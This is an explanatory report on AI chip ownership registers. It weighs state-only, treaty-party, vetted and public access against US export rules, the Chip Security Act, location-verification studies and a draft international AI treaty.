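# Who should see AI compute ownership data: from state-only access to full public release

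## What would a compute register record, and who might be allowed to read it?

A compute register is a maintained record of AI chips, the specialised processors that supply the computing power ("compute") to train and run large AI models, and of the people and firms that own them. Some designs also record where the chips are and who rents them. The idea comes from compute governance, the attempt to oversee AI through the hardware it runs on, and the purpose is to show who has the means to build the most capable models. No complete register is publicly known to exist, so decisions about who may read one still concern proposed registers.

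### AI chips and why they are easier to track

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, began as chips for drawing images on screens. Researchers started using them to train neural networks around 2010, and chipmakers now sell versions meant for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes these from gaming cards by how fast they exchange data with one another, which allows thousands of them to work on a single model. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk put the price of the leading models at $10,000 to $40,000 each. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in 2022 data-centre chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced worldwide.

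A simple count of AI chips can mislead because chips differ in computing power, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, calculates this figure by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

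An AI model also needs data and algorithms, but both are hard to track. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or paper, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and while one firm is using it, another cannot. Sastry and colleagues name four related properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling. Whoever holds the chips can exclude other users, as a last resort by cutting the power. Computing power is easy to quantify, and very few firms make the chips. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms high on none.

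AI chip production is still concentrated in a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in production, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. An official who wanted to count new chips would therefore have few factories to monitor.

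Tracking chips is still difficult. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, in violation of US export controls. Governments may also have no way to locate chips sold before a register opens, so for those chips the register would depend heavily on declarations, which are formal statements in which companies or states list what they hold.

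### Owner, operator, tenant and beneficial owner

A chip's owner holds title to it. The operator runs it, usually in a data centre, and the tenant pays to use it. The beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls the legal owner, perhaps through a string of other companies. One firm can fill all four roles, as Google does when it trains its own models on its own chips, but the roles are often divided among several firms.

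The difference between who owns compute and who uses it is large at the top of the industry. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both own very little of that hardware. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A register that listed only owners would record nearly all of this compute under the names of those suppliers. It would also show highly concentrated ownership, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes more than 70% of the world's AI compute to five US companies.

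The legal owner of AI chips can be a company other than a well-known firm. In January 2026 the investment company Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led the financing for a $5.4 billion purchase of data-centre equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, for lease to a subsidiary of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The buyer was Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that Valor Equity Partners manages. According to a summary of the terms from the asset manager State Street, a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for this one transaction, buys the chips and leases them for five years to SpaceX, which has acquired xAI. An "owner" field would contain the vehicle's name, so a reader would need the beneficial-owner field to identify Valor and the tenant field to identify SpaceX. SpaceX also rents out some of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, so a tenant may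 also have tenants.

### The first proposals

Shavit wanted a "chip-owner directory" so that inspectors could examine a random sample of a company's AI chips for signs of a training run that broke the rules. The chips would store occasional traces of their activity. Sampling works only if the inspector knows about all of the company's chips. Suppose a firm has 20,000 chips and used 2,000 of them in a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 50 at random, and can tell whether each one took part, has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). If the firm had kept those 2,000 chips off the list, the chance would be zero, no matter how many listed chips the inspector examined.

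Shavit proposes a chain of custody for chips. An international consortium of governments would monitor the fabrication plants, and if wafers or unfinished chips went missing, the last holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would record its unique number and the owner's name, and the entry would change when the owner resold or damaged the chip. Shavit would allow an exemption for individuals as long as their share of data-centre chip purchases stays small.

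Sastry and colleagues broadened the idea into an international AI chip registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use it to detect diversion, the movement of chips to unauthorised places or users. They argue that before committing to a registry, governments should ask what privacy interests it might infringe, how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it and how far it could exclude small consumers. They suggest tracking only particular chips, or only large volumes, where individuals have less privacy at stake.

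Chip registries have since become a standard part of proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found a chip location registry in seven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term.

### The life of an entry

In a May 2024 post, *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance*, Adam Jones proposes an international non-profit to keep the register and describes what should happen at each stage of a chip's life. The post is listed on the *Compute Governance* topic page of LessWrong, an online forum.

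An entry begins at manufacture, when the maker gives the chip a unique identifier and sends that identifier and the chip's details to the body that keeps the register. Ordinary serial numbers, which most makers already issue, would do for a start. Jones would prefer identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software, such as a cryptographic key built into the chip, so that an inspector could check the chip's identity from a distance.

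When chips are sold, the buyer must confirm the transfer, because otherwise a seller could report a false sale and keep the chips. Jones would prefer both sides to confirm, and would check each firm's identity when it opens an account. Shell companies would have to name the people who really control them. The change of ownership should reach the register promptly, for example within seven days.

The register would also record rentals on a similar timetable, including an end date as soon as there is one. Cloud customers often rent by the hour, which makes manual filing impractical, so Jones suggests letting tenants authorise the cloud company to record rentals on their accounts. For a low-risk rental, the entry might omit most details about the tenant and keep only enough for a later investigation.

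A chip's entry would close when the chip was destroyed. Owners would report chips that they had destroyed, lost or damaged beyond use, as well as any that were stolen. A report covering many chips might justify an inquiry, since a firm could write chips off on paper and ship them elsewhere.

Working chips can also leave the register when they are sold to small buyers. Jones would set thresholds by the type of chip, the quantity and what the seller knows about the buyer. Someone who buys a single graphics card for gaming should not be tracked. The register would still record the transfer, with a reference such as the shop's order number, so that investigators could trace the chip if it later turned up in a large training cluster. A bigger firm that later bought such chips would have to register them again. Auditors would visit retailers whose sales take large numbers of chips off the register.

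All this relies on owners to report honestly. Jones considers a treaty, national regulators that can issue fines, restrictions on supply to persistent offenders, and a deposit. The maker would pay a deposit of, say, 5% of the chip's cost, and whoever owns the chip would get the money back in instalments over five years, less a penalty if spot checks find the entry wrong. On 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, the deposit would be $30 million.

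The basic plan does not record a chip's precise location, such as the particular data centre, though Jones treats this as a possible later addition. This affects who might be allowed to read the register, because it is much less sensitive without addresses.

### Four possible readerships

Jones sets out four options for disclosure:

- State-only access: state bodies see the information about AI chips in their own state and nothing else. Jones calls this a minimum, since a government could pass a law to get the same data anyway. Each state could still decide to publish its own statistics.
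- Treaty-party access: every state that has signed up to a treaty sees all the information on the register, other states' chips included. Each would name a body to receive it, such as a national AI safety institute.
- Vetted access: trusted organisations outside government receive selected information after a review. They apply with a particular use in mind and a governance team considers it, roughly as some custodians of health data do.
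- Full public release: anyone may read all of it.

Jones favours full public release by default, arguing that it makes dangerous uses harder to hide and helps research and public trust. Jones cites the public databases of nuclear reactors and internet addresses as precedents. For the locations of secure facilities, however, Jones would consider publishing only totals or averages over several owners or sites, or sharing the locations only with trusted partners.

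The options can also be combined. A government might read its own entries in full while approved researchers see a selection and the public sees a national total.

### An invented entry

The differences are easier to see on a single record. The companies and the person in this one are fictitious.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chip type | Nvidia H100 |
| Count | 20,000 |
| Serial numbers | One for each chip |
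| Address | Brack Cloud data centre, 14 Canal Road, Country B |
| Owner | Tarn Leasing, Country A |
| Beneficial owner | Ruth Amsel, Country A |
| Tenant | Pellam AI, Country C |
| Date | 2 March 2026 |

Tarn Leasing, which Amsel controls through two holding companies, bought the chips. Brack Cloud, the operator, runs them in its own building in another country and rents them to Pellam AI, which develops large models. The entry includes a street address, which Jones's basic register does not.

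Under state-only access, Country B's government sees all eight fields because the chips are on its territory. Country A, home to both Tarn and Amsel, and Country C, where Pellam has its headquarters, see nothing. This odd result follows from sorting entries by territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows that a country's companies can hold many more or fewer positions in the AI supply chain than its territory hosts. Firms with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's territory hosts four, and its domestic firms hold one. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor territory is enough to establish government control.

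Under treaty-party access, every country in the treaty could read the full entry, however remote its connection with the chips. That would include A, B and C if all three had joined. A country that had not joined would see nothing.

The data a vetted researcher sees would depend on the approved project. A study of market concentration might need the chip type, chip count, owner, beneficial owner and date, but not the street address or serial numbers. A study of electricity demand might need only the chip count and region, with codes replacing company names.

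Full public release gives all eight fields to everyone, including Brack's competitors, Pellam's rivals and the governments that refused to join the treaty. All of this applies to record-level data, meaning individual entries. If Country B published only the total number of H100-equivalents within its borders, Tarn's 20,000 would be counted in the total but not shown separately.

### Three tests

Unilateral governance means rules that one state makes and enforces without other states' agreement. The test here is whether a government can see the entries it needs to apply its own law. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins expect states that host AI compute to be better placed to impose rules on AI systems than states that do not. Country B, for example, could send an inspector to Canal Road. But Country A could also fine Tarn, and Country C could demand safety tests from Pellam, if those governments knew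 the chips existed.

Verification means checking that declarations are true and complete. For AI chip exports, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides it into three questions: whether the chips are where they should be, whether the parties that acquire or use them are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. The invented entry's address helps answer the first question, and the names of the owner, the beneficial owner and the tenant help answer the second. None of its fields shows what Pellam is computing. Completeness is harder to judge than truth because a missing entry leaves nothing to check. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's data, estimate that outsiders can trace a little over three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to an owning company. Some of the remainder belongs to smaller known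 firms, and some has no known owner.

Privacy covers three interests that need different protection. Personal privacy concerns identifiable people, such as Amsel, whose name the entry links to her wealth, or the hobbyist with a single graphics card. Commercial secrecy concerns firms. AI developers increasingly withhold how much compute goes into their models, as Sastry and colleagues observe, because the figure helps a competitor or a rival state judge what it would cost to catch up. The count beside Pellam's name reveals part of that figure. Physical security concerns the building and the people in it. Cloud companies often release little about the location and capacity of their large data centres, but the entry gives both. Removing Amsel's name would protect her but not the building on Canal Road, and if the street address were removed to help the building, Pellam's rivals could still see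 the count.

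## What can a government do with ownership data that only it can see?

State-only access is the easiest of the four options to set up, because a government can order companies under its jurisdiction to report and then keep the results to itself. The best evidence on how this works comes from the United States, where since January 2024 the government has run one compulsory survey of AI developers, proposed a rule that would have made such reports quarterly, and put new controls on chips that companies sell or rent out abroad. None of these measures is a complete register, but each collects some of the data a register would contain.

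### What officials would use the data for

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces those limits, so it has to find out where chips go after a sale. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in an interview that this is difficult. Chips sold abroad are mostly made outside the United States, and one may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. BIS reconstructs the route from trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and checks on buyers abroad.

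A register would put those steps in one place. If inspectors found an H100 in a country where it should not be, BIS could look up the serial number and start with the last recorded holder. Officials could also search for implausible purchases. At 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 8,000 of them need at least 10 megawatts, so officials would have reason to question a company that registered 8,000 at a site with a 4-megawatt supply.

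The same entries would help a government at home. Sorted by owner and tenant, they would show which companies have enough chips to train the largest models, so officials could contact those companies before a project starts. They would also help with planning. In its 2024 proposal, BIS said the government needed to know how many US companies had the hardware for such models to decide whether to stimulate the models' development and to judge whether the defence industry could rely on having them.

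### How many chips go missing

The estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is of uncertain origin. Tavenner attributes it only to "one estimate" and equates the chips to the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Feldgoise explains how researchers produce such figures. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models from those cases to estimate the total.

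The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that nobody has detected. The true total is twice the known total if the known schemes account for half of all smuggled chips, and ten times if they account for a tenth. The same evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of five, so 450,000 is best read as an indication of scale.

A closed register would narrow this range for the government that held it. Officials could compare the number of chips shipped to a country with the number owners there still reported. The gap would measure losses without relying on catching smugglers, but it would include chips owners scrapped without reporting and miss any chip a dishonest owner still claimed to have.

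### The 2024 proposal on large computing clusters

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that is the closest the United States has come to a national compute register (Federal Register, 2024). It followed President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI models and on large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power.

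The duty to report would have fallen on any "covered U.S. person". That meant US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Either of two activities would have triggered it, whether already under way or planned for the next six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
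- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that can in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training, and whose machines are connected by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. The proposal did not specify the number format, so the cluster threshold is about 50,000 H100s if it refers to 8-bit operations and 100,000 if it refers to 16-bit operations. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under 12 days. At 40% of that speed, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data, it would take about 29 days.

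Brack Cloud's 20,000 H100s, from the invented entry, would have fallen well short of the cluster threshold even if Brack were American. But a tenant could have used them to train a very large model. Using 16-bit numbers at 40% of full speed, they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little under five months. The training trigger would then have applied to Pellam AI, the tenant conducting the run, if it was a US person. So the owner or operator of a large cluster could have had to report the cluster, while a tenant could have had to report a large training run.

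The networking condition would have left a wider gap. Machines counted as one cluster if fast links joined them directly or through other machines. Two halls of 30,000 H100s joined by a fast link would have exceeded the threshold on the 8-bit basis as a single cluster of 60,000, but without the link neither hall would have qualified. A company could therefore have owned several hundred thousand chips in scattered sites without reporting any of them under this trigger. That makes some sense if the aim is to find places where one huge training run could happen, but the rule would have produced a list of the biggest clusters, not a record of who owns AI chips.

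Reports would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A notification due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to respond, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

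Most of the questions BIS had to ask were about models: how companies protected training runs from attack, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what safety tests had found. The required questions did not mention a cluster's tenants or beneficial owners, though BIS could add questions. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if shared among 15 companies.

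The confidentiality rule came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Section 705 prohibits publishing or disclosing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Public interest in AI safety or competition would therefore not have been enough to justify releasing the data.

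President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and no final version of the rule is publicly known. BIS had already sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the largest models, so the government may hold one round of answers from them. The quarterly reports were meant to keep that information up to date. Without them, the information would omit every cluster planned since the survey.

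### The export rule of November 2026

US reporting has since shifted from clusters at home to chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips that the government never enforced.

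The new rule extends export controls to chips that are rented rather than bought. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore still rent them in a third country. Sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence. Those that already served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

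"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Measured in 8-bit operations, this is less than a sixtieth of the cluster threshold in the 2024 proposal. Brack's data centre would have 26 times the computing power of the 760-H100 threshold.

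To comply, exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. Many companies would therefore each hold some of the information in a register's beneficial-owner and tenant fields, and together they would hold much of it. BIS would receive parts of it when a company applied for a licence. A separate rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, requires certain licence applicants to list their remote end users in Belarus, China, Cuba and other named countries, which gives the government tenant data directly.

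The November rule's reporting duty is narrower. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, the re-exporter or the party transferring the chips within the country files them. For example, a distributor that sends chips to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia would file the reports. The rule's summary mentions no plan to publish them.

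Unlike entries in a register, each of these filings describes a transaction, so someone has to link it to the next one to learn where a chip is now. The filings also leave out chips that stay in the United States, where much of the world's AI compute is.

### When one state holds the data and another makes the law

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country. He had asked Washington for a list of importers, as The News International reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). In November the US had blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, and six affiliates over suspected diversion of Nvidia hardware to China. Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre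 projects not to host those firms or rent capacity to them.

A firm can easily get around a blacklist of names if it can buy through a new company. Senator Tom Cotton raised this problem in a letter to the Commerce Department. He suggested that the US help Malaysia screen the beneficial owners of its many new data-centre companies and share information with Malaysian officials where appropriate (Cotton, 2025).

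A register with state-only access would meet Johari's need, since Malaysia would see every entry for chips on its territory. The US government's sales records would end at the Malaysian border, and it could not read the entries showing what happened to the chips next, even though the law at stake is American. It would have to trust Malaysia to check those entries, and the two governments want different things. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on the same day that Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept restrictions that barred Chinese companies from investing there.

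State-only access therefore works best for rules about chips and companies inside a state's own borders, such as a safety requirement for domestic training runs. It works poorly for export controls, the most developed use of ownership data so far. A government can partly fill the gaps by demanding information from its own exporters, as the US does, or by agreeing with other governments to match exporters' records against importers'. It can also try to track the chips themselves.

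### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported AI chips traceable, is meant to take that last approach. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from his office. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported. The mechanism would have to let officials verify, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the chip.

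The bill leaves the mechanism open, so it could be a physical audit at the buyer's site or a signal from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date of an inspection can bring chips in for the day or move others out, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

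In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

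The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Lawmakers put a group of export-control bills on a fast track after a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, The Business Times, 2026). The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the Act (*Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, Techkoll, 2026). Both chambers still had to hold final votes.

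### CSET's study of location checks

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the fullest assessment of the idea. It rates five kinds of method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods included inspections in person, by post and by video, and software that keeps an inventory of chips. Only physical inspection and one type of geolocation, ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

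Ping-based verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. The chip's answer includes proof of its identity. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. GPS works less well because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake.

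The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. The researchers describe the cost of a system as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was less cautious, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

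CSET concludes that such a system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of serious shortcomings that have had too little attention. Some limits follow from how the method works. A fast answer rules out distant places, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. Chips that smugglers have disconnected send no answer, so officials would need inspectors to follow up on any chip that doesn't respond. A banned company could also use a chip over the internet while the chip stays where its owner said it was, and officials would need tenant data to find that out.

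Location checks also require a record of where each chip is supposed to be. The CSET researchers recommend that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, keep this record for every chip and update it as chips change hands. In practice, that body would be keeping a compute register. The researchers also recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that send the signals and collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer in that role might have to report its own customers, which could reduce its sales. The arrangement would widen state-only access slightly, since a private operator would see where chips were supposed to be and where they appeared to be.

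### The case for keeping the data closed

Speed is one argument for confidentiality. BIS sent out its first survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the executive order. It could act this quickly partly because the Defense Production Act already empowered it to ask for the data and required it to keep the answers secret. A public register would probably need a new law, and companies that want to keep information from competitors would have a strong reason to oppose it. A government can also start a closed register without agreement from other governments.

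The other argument is that companies report more candidly when rivals cannot read their answers. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would report their plans for the next six months, details of their cyber defences, and the results of tests on whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A company that expected its answers to be published would disclose as little as the law allowed. BIS also relies on companies to voluntarily report their own export violations, and publicity would discourage that.

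Secrecy can also make it safer for a company to lie. If a company declares 5,000 chips when it has 15,000, a supplier, former employee or competitor might recognise the figure as false, but only if they could see it. Whether secrecy makes reporting more or less honest depends on the kind of information. Only the company knows its plans and test results, so the government gains from promising to protect them. Outsiders can observe a good deal about a large data centre, so its owner would risk more by misreporting it publicly than confidentially.

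### Errors, favouritism and too few staff

A mistake in a closed register can last for years. Suppose a clerk records Brack's 20,000 chips as 2,000. Brack may never see the entry, and nobody outside the government could spot the error. Outside investigators have shown that they can help trace chips and their owners. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It also traced the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer that the US was already examining. C4ADS did this without a register, and it would still have to work without one if only the state had access.

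Favouritism is harder to detect than error. BIS decides case by case on licences for data centres that serve customers in the restricted countries. If it approved one company and refused another with similar owners and customers, the refused company could not compare the two cases. The agency that holds the data also does not necessarily make the decision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. A legislature could limit the danger without publishing anything, for instance by letting auditors and a few of its members read the entries and the decisions based on them.

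When only the government can read a register, the data also gets only as much analysis as the government will pay for. At most 15 companies would have reported under the 2024 proposal, and a small team could have read their reports. A full register would cover millions of chips, with resales and rentals to record every day. Feldgoise says that export enforcement is already struggling to cope with AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $12 million in federal spending over 2026 to 2031, the price of 400 H100s at $30,000 each.

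### A database worth stealing

BIS called the information it wanted in 2024 "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. The first notifications were to arrive by email. Because so few companies would have reported, a single theft could have revealed the locations, computing power and planned uses of the largest US clusters.

Thieves have taken more closely guarded government files than these. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The most likely thief of a compute register is a rival state, which could use it to find targets for espionage or to judge how far behind it is. The owners might not learn of the theft for months, and until then they would keep protecting their sites as if the addresses were secret.

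A government can limit the harm from a data theft by collecting less. Jones's basic plan records no addresses, so a stolen copy would reveal who owned the chips but not where they were. The 2024 proposal could not have left addresses out, because the executive order required each cluster's location. But the government could have stored them separately, so that an intruder would have to break into two systems to match a company with a building.

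## What does sharing ownership data among treaty parties add, and what does it risk?

Sharing ownership data among treaty parties would let every member government compare registers and find missing chips. If Country A's register showed 10,000 AI chips exported to Country B last year and Country B's showed only 7,000 arriving, any member could see that 3,000 were missing. Under state-only access, neither government would notice, because each sees only its own register. But sharing would also give every member a detailed picture of its rivals' computing power.

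### Matching records across borders

If both registers list serial numbers, investigators can identify which 3,000 chips are missing. Serial numbers also expose swaps that totals would hide. If a distributor in B sold 3,000 H100s to a smuggler and replaced them with older chips, both countries might report 10,000 chips, but 3,000 of the serial numbers would not match.

Many mismatches would be innocent. A may count chips when they leave port and B when they arrive, so a shipment at sea on the reporting date would appear in only one register. Or A may count chips while B counts servers, so B would record 10,000 chips as 1,250 eight-chip servers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have this problem when they declare imports and exports of certain chemicals. The two sides' figures often disagree because governments apply different thresholds or count at different times. Without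 common counting rules, members of a compute treaty would struggle to tell diversion from clerical error.

Matching works only for transactions that two governments record. A country's chip count at the end of a year should equal its count at the start, plus production and imports, minus exports and destroyed chips. Imports and exports should also appear in another country's register, but production and destruction do not. A state that makes its own AI chips, as China does, could leave some of them out, and no foreign entry would contradict it. There would also be no mismatch if a dishonest exporter and importer both left out the same shipment.

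A treaty would therefore need other checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest first locating chips, either by monitoring the factories or by combining declarations with physical inspections, and then tracking them with cameras or secure devices on the chips. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many scattered sites.

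Shared records would also show when one person controls chips in several countries. Suppose Ruth Amsel, the beneficial owner in the invented entry, controls companies that hold 15,000 H100s in each of four countries. Each government sees a holding far below the 50,000 or more that the 2024 US proposal would have covered, but someone who can read all four registers sees that she controls 60,000. Finding this total requires the beneficial-owner field, while matching shipments requires only serial numbers and countries, so street addresses could be left out of the shared records for both tasks.

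Governments could also match their registers without each reading every entry. States under nuclear safeguards report their imports and exports of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compares the reports from both sides. A similar body for chips could tell A and B about the missing 3,000 without showing either country the other's register. Governments that distrusted this body might want to see the entries themselves, unless cryptographic proofs could assure them that a declaration was honest.

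### MIRI's draft agreement

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have agreed to share chip records with the other, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty under which they would. MIRI is a US non-profit that warns that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this and propose building up to it in stages.

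The register would cover every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even on the lower reading of its threshold, the 2024 US proposal applied only to clusters about 3,000 times as large. MIRI set its threshold so low because the draft is meant to prevent secret training, including on small clusters. Using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, above which it is banned. Someone with a cluster too small to register could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

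Each member would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate monitoring. Members would update their registers at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. For moves abroad, the sending and receiving states would both coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In the example, the technical body would know about all 10,000 chips before they left A, so it could ask about the missing 3,000 as soon as the shipment reached B.

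Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction, which would make false write-offs harder.

The draft requires each entry to give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It does not require entries to name the owner, the beneficial owner or the tenant. Brack Cloud's entry would show 20,000 H100s at 14 Canal Road, with no mention of Tarn Leasing, Amsel or Pellam AI. Omitting ownership suits the draft's main purpose, because inspectors at the site would check how the chips were being used, whoever owned them. But the entries would not reveal Amsel's holdings in four countries, and a government enforcing export controls would still have to find out who the customers were.

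Article X of the draft requires the technical body to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including the registers. No other member has that right. The two governments initially make up the Executive Council, which may share sensitive information with members it invites to its discussions.

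The draft therefore creates two levels of access. Japan, for example, would have to give the United States and China the location of every large cluster on its territory, but it would have no automatic right to see theirs. A Japanese cloud company's chip counts would go to the governments of countries where many of its strongest competitors are based. A country in Malaysia's position, which needs importers' records to enforce the rules, would still have to ask for them.

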